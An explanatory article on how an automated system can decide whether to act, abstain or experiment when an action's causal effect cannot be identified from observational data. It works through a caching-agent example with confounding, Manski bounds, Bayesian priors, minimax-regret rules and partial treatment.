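# Act, Abstain or Experiment: Deciding When an Automated System Cannot Identify an Action's Causal Effect

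## What it means that an action's effect cannot be identified

A causal effect is the difference an action itself makes to an outcome. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing past cases in which someone took the action with cases in which no one did. For some actions, the effect cannot be determined from any number of such cases, because the cases also differed in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers call such an effect unidentified. An automated system deciding whether to take such an action needs a rule for choosing without knowing the effect, and several such rules exist.

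For example, an operations agent, a program that runs part of a company's computing, might have to decide whether to turn on a cache for incoming jobs. A cache stores copies of recently used data for quick access. It can speed a job up, but it can also take memory the job needs or supply out-of-date data. The cache is off by default. Until now, human engineers have used their own judgment to decide which jobs to turn it on for. The agent has their logs, which record whether the cache was on for each job and whether the job succeeded. The engineers turned the cache on for 40% of the jobs. Of those, 80% succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest.

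The agent can act by turning the cache on for all incoming jobs or for some share of them. It can abstain, leaving the cache off because its effect is unknown rather than because evidence shows it does no good. Or it can experiment by tossing a coin for each job over a trial period, caching the jobs that land heads, and deciding afterwards. Abstaining has consequences too. If the cache would have raised the success rate by ten points, leaving it off loses a hundred successful jobs in every thousand, as many as turning on a cache that lowered the rate by ten points. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), a proposed safety check for AI agents that use software tools, accordingly scores the refusal of a beneficial action as a missed opportunity.

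### Seeing and doing

The twenty-point gap in the logs is a fact about jobs that engineers chose to cache. The agent needs a prediction about jobs that it would cache itself. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, illustrates the difference with a barometer. A falling reading is news of a storm if one merely observes it, and no news at all if one has just forced the needle down. Ordinary probability theory has a single notation for both situations, P(y | x), the probability of y given x. Pearl adds P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x by intervention. Write T = 1 for a cached job, T = 0 for an uncached one and Y = 1 for success. The logs supply P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | T = 0) = 0.6. The causal effect, θ, is something else:

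θ = P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0))

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explains this using three regimes. In the first, the decision-maker gives the treatment. In the second, the decision-maker withholds it. In the third, an outside party chooses whether to give it. The data come from the third regime but the decision concerns the first two, so the data can't inform the decision without an assumption that connects the regimes. The simplest assumption is that the outcome, given the treatment, has the same distribution in all three, which Dawid warns is often hard to justify. For the cache, it would mean that a cached job's chance of success is the same whether an engineer picked the job for caching or the agent cached it as a matter of policy.

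This assumption usually fails because of a confounder, a factor that influences both whether someone takes the action and how things turn out. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a 1995 paper (Galles and Pearl, 2013), opens with a problem much like the agent's. Someone has to take over a production plant after watching an expert run it for a long time. They know which dials the expert consulted before each action, but they could not see all the readings. So when the plant responded, the cause may have been the expert's action or the condition shown on the dials that prompted it.

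Confounding can make the worse of two actions look like the better one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which doctors choose between two treatments. The patient's age, which is missing from the data, affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery. With one setting of the example's numbers, the better treatment would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the worse one 30%. But the doctors give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth, none of whom would recover on either treatment. The data therefore show a recovery rate of zero for the better treatment and 37.5% for the worse one, so an agent that ranked the treatments by these rates would put the worse one first.

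### Causal graphs and adjustment

Whether an effect can be computed from data depends on which variables influence which, and researchers write down their assumptions about this as a causal graph. Each variable is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that the first variable may directly influence the second, and a dashed arc between two points stands for an unmeasured common cause. Since the influence an arrow stands for may turn out to be nil, the substantive assumptions, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, are the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence. To represent an intervention, researchers delete every arrow into the variable that it sets. For example, once the agent controls the cache, the factors that used to guide the engineers' decisions no longer affect the cache.

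An effect is identified if one can compute it from the graph and unlimited data on the recorded variables. Galles and Pearl formulate this as a requirement that any two causal models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded variables also give the same effect.

The most common way to meet the requirement is backdoor adjustment. Suppose the engineers based their decisions only on job size, which the logs record, and light jobs succeed more often regardless of what the engineers decide. Ten thousand jobs might break down as follows.

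| | Cache on | Cache off |
|---|---|---|
| Light jobs | 2,975 of 3,500 succeed (85%) | 1,350 of 1,500 succeed (90%) |
| Heavy jobs | 225 of 500 succeed (45%) | 2,250 of 4,500 succeed (50%) |
| All jobs | 3,200 of 4,000 succeed (80%) | 3,600 of 6,000 succeed (60%) |

The cache costs light jobs five points and heavy jobs five points. Cached jobs still come out twenty points ahead overall, because seven-eighths of them are light. The remedy is to compare like with like and then weight each size s by its share of all jobs, instead of its share of the cached ones:

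P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) P(s)

Half of all jobs are light, so the success rate with the cache on everywhere would be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65. With the cache off everywhere, it would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, so θ = 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05.

The name refers to back-door paths in the graph, which are routes between action and outcome that begin with an arrow pointing into the action, here cache ← size → success. The formula works for any set of measured variables that blocks all such paths and that the action does not affect. Adjusting for everything in the logs can give a wrong estimate, because holding fixed a common effect of two variables can open a path that was closed.

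Frontdoor adjustment can work even when nobody measured the confounder, provided that the action exerts its whole effect through a measured intermediate step. Pearl uses smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with a hidden genotype that might cause both a craving for nicotine and the cancer. By assumption the genotype has no influence on tar except through smoking, so one can read the effect of smoking on tar straight off the data. The genotype does distort the link between tar and cancer, but again only by way of smoking, and adjusting for smoking removes the distortion. Chaining the two results, with x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, gives

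P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

For the cache, the intermediate step might be the share of data requests that the cache serves. The method would fail if the cache also slowed jobs by occupying memory, since that effect bypasses the measured step. It would also fail if an unrecorded feature of the jobs, such as their size, affected how often the cache could serve them.

### The smallest graph in which identification fails

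If the size column is deleted from the logs, the graph has only an action, an outcome, an arrow from the action to the outcome, and a dashed arc for their unmeasured common cause. The system then has no variable to adjust for and no intermediate step to use. Pearl states that no general method can compute the effect from observed data when a graph contains this pattern.

Suppose that in one possible world the engineers cached jobs at random and the cache raises the success rate by twenty points, while in another the table above holds and the cache lowers it by five. Both worlds fit the graph and produce the same logs, with 40% of jobs cached, 80% success with the cache and 60% without. Any procedure that uses only those logs must therefore return the same answer in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. The graph cannot distinguish the two worlds either, because it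 does not specify the sign or size of any effect. In the example of the two treatments, Bareinboim and colleagues reverse a single sign and obtain a model with the same graph and the opposite best treatment.

This problem is different from having too little data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed asking what would still be unknown if one knew the full probability distribution of the observations. That knowledge would eliminate statistical imprecision but not a failure of identification. With 1,000 logged jobs, the twenty-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about five and a half points. With a million jobs, the margin falls below a fifth of a point. The agent would then know the raw gap almost perfectly but would be no closer to knowing which of the two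 worlds it was in.

Manski says that identification problems in general can be eased by better data but not by more of the same data. A log that also records job size would be better data if size is the only confounder. So would a log of jobs whose cache setting was decided by a coin toss, since the toss and a job's success have no common cause. R. A. Fisher introduced randomised field trials with this in mind. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was.

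### What the logs still establish

Even when an effect is unidentified, the data can limit the values it could take. In 1990 Manski showed how to calculate the range of effects consistent with the data without assuming anything about how people chose the action. For a yes-or-no action and a yes-or-no outcome, the derivation needs only the law of total probability. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) also sets out this derivation.

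Start with the success rate if the agent cached every job. The logs cover the 40% of jobs that engineers did cache, of which 80% succeeded. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have fared with the cache. Call their unknown success rate q₁. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × q₁ = 0.32 + 0.6q₁

Since q₁ is a proportion, it lies between 0 and 1, and the success rate under do(T = 1) lies in [0.32, 0.92]. The same reasoning applies to caching nothing. The logs now cover the 60% of jobs that ran uncached, and the missing number is q₀, the rate at which the cached jobs would have succeeded without the cache:

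P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × q₀ = 0.36 + 0.4q₀

This rate lies in [0.36, 0.76]. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the effect:

θ = −0.04 + 0.6q₁ − 0.4q₀

The cache's effect, θ, is at its worst, −0.44, if q₁ = 0 and q₀ = 1, and at its best, 0.56, if q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0. The effect therefore lies in [−0.44, 0.56], which has midpoint 0.06 and half-width 0.5. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) gives the usual names for such limits, "no assumptions" or "worst case" bounds. The range between them is the identified set.

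The raw difference of +0.20 is one point in that range. It corresponds to q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.6, which assumes that the jobs the engineers picked and the jobs they passed over would have done equally well with the cache, and equally well without it. In the scenario with light and heavy jobs, q₁ is 0.55 and q₀ is 0.85, and the formula gives −0.05. The logs fit both pairs of values equally well.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the range has a width of exactly 1 whatever the data, because one of the two outcomes is missing for each job. The range also always includes zero, as *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) notes for worst-case bounds in general, because the logs cannot rule out that every job would have ended the same way with or without the cache. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, considers such bounds often uninteresting in practice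 for this reason, and reports that the statistician William Cochran tried the same idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and dropped it as too conservative. That criticism is fair if the aim is to learn whether the cache helps or harms. But the logs have halved the range, which would run from −1 to 1 without them, and a decision rule can use the end points even when they have opposite signs.

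Narrower bounds require further assumptions. The crudest is that the cache never harms any job. Ding explains that, for treatments in general, assuming no harm raises the lower bound to zero and leaves the upper bound unchanged. But the agent would then be assuming an answer to the question it is trying to settle.

An instrument is more useful. It is a recorded factor that changes how often people take the action but is unrelated to how the cases would respond to it. Suppose the jobs were assigned at random to two clusters of equal size, and the engineers cached 70% of jobs on one cluster and 10% on the other. On both clusters, 80% of cached jobs and 60% of uncached jobs succeeded. Repeating the calculation for each cluster gives two ranges, and the true value must lie in both. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general formula, which takes the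 highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

- With the cache on, the clusters give [0.56, 0.86] and [0.08, 0.98], which overlap in [0.56, 0.86].
- With the cache off, they give [0.18, 0.88] and [0.54, 0.64], which overlap in [0.54, 0.64].

The effect now lies in [−0.08, 0.32], a range less than half as wide as before, though one that still includes zero.

An analyst can also assume a limit on the confounding itself. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) does this with a number c, which caps how far knowing a job's outcome under one cache setting could shift the probability that the job received that setting. If c is 0.05, the paper's formulas put θ between about 0.06 and 0.36, so the cache helps. If c is 0.2, the range includes zero again. In the world of light and heavy jobs, c must be at least 0.2, because 80% of the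 jobs that would fail without the cache ran without it, compared with 60% of all jobs. Whether we can conclude that the cache helps therefore depends on c, which the logs do not contain. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

### The main answers

The agent in the example has no second cluster and no defensible value for c. It has only a raw difference of +0.20 and a range from −0.44 to 0.56, and jobs are still arriving. There are five main competing views on what it should do.

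One response is to act on the best available estimate, on the grounds that waiting and refusing can also do harm and that some estimate is always better than none. Another is to accept the bounds and cache only a share of the jobs, choosing the share by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. A more cautious response is to leave things as they are until someone can show that the action does no harm. A fourth is to run a trial whenever the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after seeing the evidence rather than before, exceeds the cost of the trial. Rovai combines several of these ideas in a single procedure. It lets an action run only with a causal certificate, a checkable statement of the assumptions and evidence behind the action's estimated effect. If the effect is unidentified, the procedure calls for an experiment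 or abstention.

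## The case for acting on the best available estimate

Standard decision theory treats an unidentified effect like any other unknown quantity. The decision-maker lists the values the effect could take, gives each a probability, and picks the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. Manski, who favours other rules when the probabilities lack credibility, traces this advice to the late 1700s. Under this rule, abstaining has no special status. Leaving the cache off has its own expected utility, and the agent should choose it only if that is higher than the expected utility of turning the cache on.

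Suppose every successful job is worth the same and the cache costs nothing to run. Turning it on for all jobs changes the success rate by θ, so the agent should turn it on if the mean of its probability distribution for θ is above zero. The logs limit θ to between −0.44 and 0.56. The agent has to supply its own probabilities for the values within that range, which statisticians call a prior.

A uniform prior spreads the probability evenly, so its mean is the midpoint of the range, (−0.44 + 0.56)/2 = +0.06. An agent with this prior expects 60 extra successes per thousand jobs and turns the cache on, even though it puts the chance of harm at 44%. A more pessimistic agent with the same logs might use a triangular prior that peaks at −0.44 and falls linearly to zero at 0.56. Its mean is (−0.44 − 0.44 + 0.56)/3, or about −0.107, so this agent expects 107 fewer successes per thousand jobs and leaves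 the cache off.

The agent need not choose between such priors arbitrarily. Because θ = −0.04 + 0.6q₁ − 0.4q₀, it needs only the expected values of q₁, the share of uncached jobs that would have succeeded with the cache, and q₀, the share of cached jobs that would have succeeded without it. Someone who knows the engineers may well have a view on both. If the engineers tended to cache jobs that would have done well anyway, q₀ might be about 0.75, slightly below the 80% success rate those jobs achieved. The agent should then turn the cache on if its expected value for q₁ is above about 0.57. That threshold is below the uncached jobs' actual success rate of 60%, so the cache could be worth turning on even if it slightly lowered their success rate.

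### Why more logs do not correct the prior

Priors usually matter less as data accumulate. Two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is fair will end up agreeing if they watch enough tosses. Inside the bounds this does not happen. Write φ for everything that unlimited logs would reveal, which is the share of jobs cached and the two success rates, and λ for the pair q₁ and q₀. The probability of seeing any particular set of logs D depends on φ alone, so Bayes' rule gives

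p(φ, λ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) p(φ) p(λ | φ)

The data enter only through the term p(D | φ), which does not contain λ. It follows that

p(λ | φ, D) = p(λ | φ)

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) notes that this equality holds for any dataset. An agent that starts out giving equal odds to the world where the cache helps by twenty points and the one where it harms by five will still give them equal odds after a million jobs, because the logs are equally likely in both.

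Logs can change beliefs about θ indirectly, because the bounds depend on φ, but once the agent knows φ precisely, more logs add nothing. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, point out that the Bayesian decision therefore depends on the prior even with unlimited data. A system can check whether it has reached that stage. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) separates the effects that further records might rule out from those that, with high probability, they cannot. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method could detect when more records would not help to find the best action.

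Averaging over several assumptions does not solve the problem. The agent might give a 50% chance to the hypothesis that the engineers' choices were as good as random, which makes θ equal to the raw difference of 0.20, and otherwise use the uniform prior. Its expected effect would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13. But if it holds the same beliefs about φ under both alternatives, the 50% will never change, however much log data the agent collects. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* studies such mixtures and describes a case where the weight on the convenient assumption settles strictly between zero and one, so no amount of data fully supports or refutes it.

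### Deciding takes less than estimating

Another argument for acting does not need a prior. The agent only has to know whether θ is above zero, or above some other threshold if running the cache takes resources, not how large θ is. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that researchers and businesses often overlook this difference. A biased estimate still leads to the right action if the bias has not pushed it across the threshold. If the cache's true effect is +0.05, the raw difference of +0.20 is four times too large, but an agent that relies on it still makes the right choice. In the world of light and heavy jobs, where the true effect is −0.05, relying on the same estimate leads the agent to do harm.

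Confounded data can even lead to better decisions than a trial, because they are usually far more plentiful. Suppose the cache raises the success rate from 65% to 70%. In a trial with 100 cached and 100 uncached jobs, the uncached jobs would come out ahead by chance about 22% of the time. Ten thousand logged jobs with a twenty-point raw gap in favor of the cached jobs would almost never favor the wrong choice. If the cache instead lowers the rate from 70% to 65%, the trial still favors the wrong choice about 22% of the time, but the logs now do so practically every time.

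Fernández-Loría and Provost accordingly claim only that confounded data do as well as experimental data, or better, when larger effects are the ones more likely to be overestimated, or when the extra precision from cheap data outweighs the bias. They illustrate a related point with data on nearly 14 million users from the advertising platform Criteo, which had randomly chosen who would see an ad. One model predicted how much the ad would raise each user's chance of converting (doing what the advertiser wanted). A simpler model, trained only on people who had not seen the ad, predicted who would convert without it. Using the simpler model to choose who should see the ad produced at least as many extra conversions at any given cost as using the first model.

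That is good evidence that a crude model can rank people well. It is weaker support for acting in the cache agent's case, because the agent has to decide whether the action helps at all. Criteo's randomised data also allowed a check on which model did better, and the agent has no such check. To rule out that confounding has changed the sign of its estimate, the agent would have to show that the bias is smaller than 0.20, which is equivalent to showing that θ is positive. The logs are compatible with a bias of up to 0.64.

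### When all the models that fit the data agree

The agent could be sure of its decision without knowing θ if the same action were best under every causal model that fits the logs. This happens when the threshold lies outside the bounds. If the cache cost so much that it had to raise the success rate by 60 points to be worth using, the agent could refuse without assuming anything about the engineers, since the effect is at most 56 points. With a threshold of zero, acting is better under some models that fit the logs and worse under others. If the agent could defend a tight enough limit on the confounding, acting would be better under all the remaining models.

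Sometimes the causal graph is enough to eliminate an option. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), leaving a certain variable alone produces an average of the results of setting it to each of its possible values. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so in every model with that graph, leaving the variable alone is never better than the best setting. This argument does not apply to the cache, because an unmeasured common cause affects both its setting and a job's success. The engineers, who achieved a 68% success rate overall, might do better than either caching everything or caching nothing if they can tell which jobs suit the cache.

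*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that agreement isn't guaranteed even when every action appears in the records.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) propose using interventions to establish agreement. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It picks an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, by default the lowest-cost one, carries it out on the real system, and discards every candidate that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost would separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention below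 that cost, including those the procedure never ran.

Researchers tested this on image classifiers trained on pictures of digits in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to issue a certificate. Its main weakness is that it assumes the truth is among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates covering that unit could be void without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates.

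None of this justifies acting on logs alone. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only by observation, however much data it has, the worst-case error rate on interventions is at least half the highest rate at which two models that fit the data disagree.

### Incredible certitude

Manski objects mainly that acting on a best estimate encourages "incredible certitude", which means making exact predictions from assumptions that nobody can support. He blames incentives, because scientists earn rewards for strong, novel findings and the public wants clear recommendations. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts reach contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Two cache agents would be doing this if one reported +0.06 as its finding and the other reported −0.107. Manski would have them report the interval instead.

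This objection is strongest against a system that takes the raw difference of +0.20 to be the effect. It is weaker against one that uses an explicit prior, since an agent that puts the chance of harm at 44% isn't treating the effect as certain. Manski objects to priors on different grounds. A decision-maker may have no credible basis for any particular distribution, and an average over a distribution they don't believe is no guide to action.

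*Positive tails and normative dogs*, a reply to Manski about clinical guidelines, argues that judgement is unavoidable and should be explicit so that other people can dispute it. If the agent must treat all jobs alike and follows minimax regret, Manski's preferred alternative, it will pick whichever option is better at the midpoint of the range, just as it would with a uniform prior. On this view, it has adopted a prior without defending it. The reply adds that assumptions that narrow the bounds are themselves uncertain, so they need probabilities too. It cites Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which already bases guidance on decision models that combine evidence with stated judgements.

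Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, adds that rules that guard against the worst of many priors can lead to inconsistent choices. They can violate the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer an option if an event happened, and also if it didn't, should prefer it before finding out. Someone who follows such a rule may also accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain. Sims still finds worst-case calculations useful for discovering priors that a decision-maker might, on reflection, accept.

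I think these replies show that an agent can't avoid making a judgement by declining to state a prior. But they don't help it choose between the uniform and triangular priors, and for the cache, that choice determines the decision.

### Using a set of priors

Robust Bayes rules take a middle position. The agent adopts a set of priors and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. In a common version, it holds a single prior about φ, which the logs can correct, and allows every possible distribution inside the bounds, where the logs can't correct a prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) makes the same division when estimating effects, so it gives probabilities for where the bounds lie but not for where the true effect lies between them.

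Christensen and colleagues turn this into a decision procedure. For each option, they compute the largest possible regret within the bounds, average it over the remaining uncertainty about φ, and choose the option with the smallest average. With φ known, leaving the cache off could forgo up to 0.56 and turning it on could lose up to 0.44, so an agent that must treat all jobs alike turns it on. The averaging matters when data are limited. Christensen and colleagues used 14 trials of job-training programmes to decide whether to offer training to young men and young women in Germany. For some groups, their procedure gave a different recommendation than treating the trials' estimates as exact would have.

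A set of priors can still produce the kind of inconsistency that worries Sims. In an example from Lim (2026), *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, a policy's effect lies either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, with equal probability, and the decision-maker is sure only that it averages zero. Approving the policy is therefore worth the same as rejecting it. Suppose a study can identify the correct range 80% of the time. If it points to the negative range, the worst prior in the set has effects of −3 and 3, for an expected effect of −1.8. If it points to the positive range, the worst prior has effects of −1 and 1, for an expected effect of +0.6. These average −0.6, so the prospect of a study makes approval look worse than rejection. The inconsistency arises because no single prior in the set yields both expected effects. Lim concludes that one should apply the worst case after seeing the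 data only if the set lets beliefs inside each range vary independently of beliefs inside the others. The version that allows every distribution inside the bounds passes this test.

The rule can also recommend treating only some cases. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study a decision-maker who thinks that φ has one of two mirror-image values, equally likely beforehand, and who allows any belief inside the bounds. They prove that if the bounds include zero, the only optimal choice after seeing the data is to treat a fraction of the population. With the cache's bounds, the fraction would be 0.56/(0.56 + 0.44), or 56% of jobs, if the data favoured the cache, and 44% if they did not. An agent with a single prior would cache every job or none, unless its expected effect was exactly zero.

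## The case for acting on bounds and dividing the risk

An agent without a defensible prior can still calculate the most it could lose. Since the cache's effect, θ, lies between −0.44 and 0.56, caching every job could reduce successes by up to 440 per thousand jobs, and caching none could forgo up to 560. These shortfalls from the best choice in hindsight are called regrets. The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Maximin instead compares only the options' worst outcomes, whether or not anything better was achievable.

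### Caching a share of the jobs

The agent can also cache a randomly chosen share, a, of the jobs, which changes the overall success rate by aθ. If θ is positive, the agent should have cached everything, and its regret is (1 − a)θ. If θ is negative, it should have cached nothing, and its regret is a|θ|. Its largest regret within the bounds is therefore

max{0.56(1 − a), 0.44a}

As a rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving 0.56(1 − a) = 0.44a gives a = 0.56, and the largest regret is then 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246. The table gives regrets in successful jobs per thousand, including those for the two possible worlds that fit the logs, one with θ = −0.05 and the other with θ = +0.20.

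| Share cached | θ = −0.44 | θ = −0.05 | θ = +0.20 | θ = +0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 560 |
| 56% | 246 | 28 | 88 | 246 |
| All | 440 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Manski derives the general rule that if the effect lies between −l and u, with l and u both positive, the share treated is u/(u + l) and the largest regret is ul/(u + l). If the bounds exclude zero, the agent treats everyone or no one. For the cache, the share is the 32% of logged jobs that succeeded with it plus the 24% that failed without it, or 56%. Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) makes the general point that the share rises with a treatment's observed success and falls with the alternative's.

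No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.246. Suppose the effect is +0.56 with probability 0.44 and −0.44 with probability 0.56. The average effect is then zero, and every share the agent could choose has the same expected regret, 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.246. A rule's largest regret is at least as large as its expected regret, so no rule can do better.

An agent that had to treat all jobs alike would still turn the cache on. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) compares planners who can divide a population with those who cannot. If the rule would treat a share z of the population, a planner who can divide it faces a largest regret of z(1 − z). A planner who cannot divide it treats everyone if z is at least one half, and then faces a largest regret of 1 − z. For the cache, dividing the jobs cuts the largest regret from 0.44 to 0.246.

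Dividing helps because the two worst cases cannot both be true. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates this with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but they don't know which, and giving a patient both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will certainly survive. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy.

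The protection lowers the expected number of successes. An agent with the uniform prior expects the cache to add 60 successes per thousand jobs, so it expects to lose 26 of them by caching 56% of jobs instead of all of them. An agent with the pessimistic triangular prior would rather leave the cache off, and expects caching 56% of jobs to lose about 60 successes per thousand. Someone who trusts either prior therefore has no reason to divide the jobs. The case for dividing them rests on having no good grounds for preferring one prior to the other.

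### Adding sampling error

So far the agent has known the bounds exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, set out a simple model that includes both problems. The agent sees an estimate μ̂, which has a normal distribution around some quantity μ with standard error σ. The effect that matters, θ, lies within a known distance k of μ:

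μ̂ ~ N(μ, σ²), μ − k ≤ θ ≤ μ + k

More data of the same kind reduces σ but not k. For the logs, μ is the midpoint of the bounds, 0.06, and k is 0.5. The model also applies to a trial run in a different setting from the one where the agent will use the result. Suppose the agent tests the cache on a spare cluster with 100 cached and 100 uncached jobs, which gives a standard error of about 0.066. If the effect on live jobs could differ from the effect on the spare cluster by up to ten percentage points, k is 0.10.

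Jörg Stoye solved this problem in 2012, and Kohei Yata later extended the solution to decisions that use several estimates. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the agent minimizes its largest expected regret by caching everything when the estimate μ̂ is positive and nothing when it is negative, just as it would if k were zero. If k is larger, the agent has to divide the jobs for at least some values of μ̂.

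The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose the agent follows the sign of its estimate and the true effect is as high as μ allows, θ = μ + k. The agent wrongly leaves the cache off with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so its expected regret is

(μ + k) Φ(−μ/σ)

At μ = 0, this equals k/2. Its slope there is 1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)), which is zero exactly when k = σ√(π/2). If k is larger, the slope is negative, and regret rises above k/2 when μ is slightly below zero. The evidence then points the wrong way, and an agent with precise data follows it nearly every time. As σ approaches zero, the largest regret approaches k, but dividing the jobs can hold it at k/2. When k is small compared with σ, deliberate division is unnecessary because sampling error already makes the decision close to a coin toss when μ is near zero.

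For the trial on the spare cluster, the threshold is about 0.083. If the agent is confident that the live effect is within eight points of the test effect, it should follow the sign of the result. If the gap could be ten points, it should sometimes divide. For the logs, where k is 0.5, σ would have to be about 0.4 to justify following the sign, but a log of 1,000 jobs has a σ of about 0.016.

### Many rules with the same guarantee

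*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that, in a model with normally distributed data and bounds that include zero for some range of μ, no rule can be discarded on the grounds that another rule always matches or beats it. Over that range, the same data could come from a helpful cache or a harmful one, so a rule that caches more jobs does better in one case and worse in the other. Choosing between rules therefore requires a further criterion, such as minimax regret.

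Minimax regret narrows the choice, but not to a single rule. When k is sufficiently large compared with σ, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules have the smallest possible largest regret. One, which comes from the earlier work of Stoye and Yata, caches the share

Φ(μ̂ / √(2k²/π − σ²))

This share is never exactly zero or one. Montiel Olea and colleagues add a rule that follows a straight line between two cutoffs:

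- cache nothing if μ̂ is below −k*;
- cache the share (μ̂ + k*)/(2k*) if μ̂ is between −k* and k*;
- cache everything if μ̂ is above k*.

The cutoff solves k* = k(1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)) and is always less than k. In the trial on the spare cluster, where k is 0.10, the cutoff is about 0.073. If the trial showed a gain of five points, the straight-line rule would cache 84% of jobs and the curved rule 87%. If it showed a gain of eight points, the curved rule would cache 96% and the straight-line rule would cache everything, even though the estimated bounds, from −2 to 18 points, would still include zero.

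The rules tie because minimax regret depends only on the worst case. Both rules have their highest regret, k/2, at μ = 0, so their performance elsewhere does not affect the comparison. The difference can still matter. If k is 0.5, σ is negligible and the estimate is 0.5, the effect lies between 0 and 1, so the cache cannot lower the success rate, but the curved rule still leaves about 11% of jobs uncached.

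Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore prefer the straight-line rule. Among a broad class of symmetric rules that cache more jobs as the estimate rises, it divides the jobs over the narrowest range of estimates. They also compare the two rules' largest regret at each value of μ. For many combinations of k and σ, they find that the two rules tie at μ = 0 and the straight-line rule has smaller regret at every other value.

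Their results also give a way to check how much confounding it would take to change a decision. If the estimated gain is five points, a conventional analysis would put the threshold at five points, because a larger bias could reverse the estimate's sign. With a standard error of 6.6 points, the straight-line rule still caches every job until the possible bias exceeds about nine points. The gap between the two thresholds shrinks as the estimate grows relative to its standard error, and it is practically zero for the logs' raw difference of 20 points.

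Once k is above the threshold, the lowest achievable maximum regret is k/2, regardless of σ. With the no-assumption bounds, this is 0.25, slightly more than the 0.246 for the actual logs because it covers the hardest case, in which the midpoint is zero.

### Extending the results to ordinary data

These results assume normally distributed estimates with a known standard error. Statisticians usually justify such assumptions by letting the sample size grow without limit. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, August 2026) explains why this approach is unhelpful here. Sampling error vanishes in the limit while k stays the same, so only the identification problem remains, and too many rules appear equally good.

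They instead use an approximation in which k shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so the ratio between the two, which determines whether the agent should divide, stays fixed. The shrinking is a mathematical device, and they do not suggest that real bounds narrow as data accumulate. They centre the approximation on the value of μ at which the unavoidable regret is greatest. They use it to prove that rules of the kind Stoye and Yata found are approximately optimal for a large class of ordinary datasets, with estimated standard errors in place of known ones.

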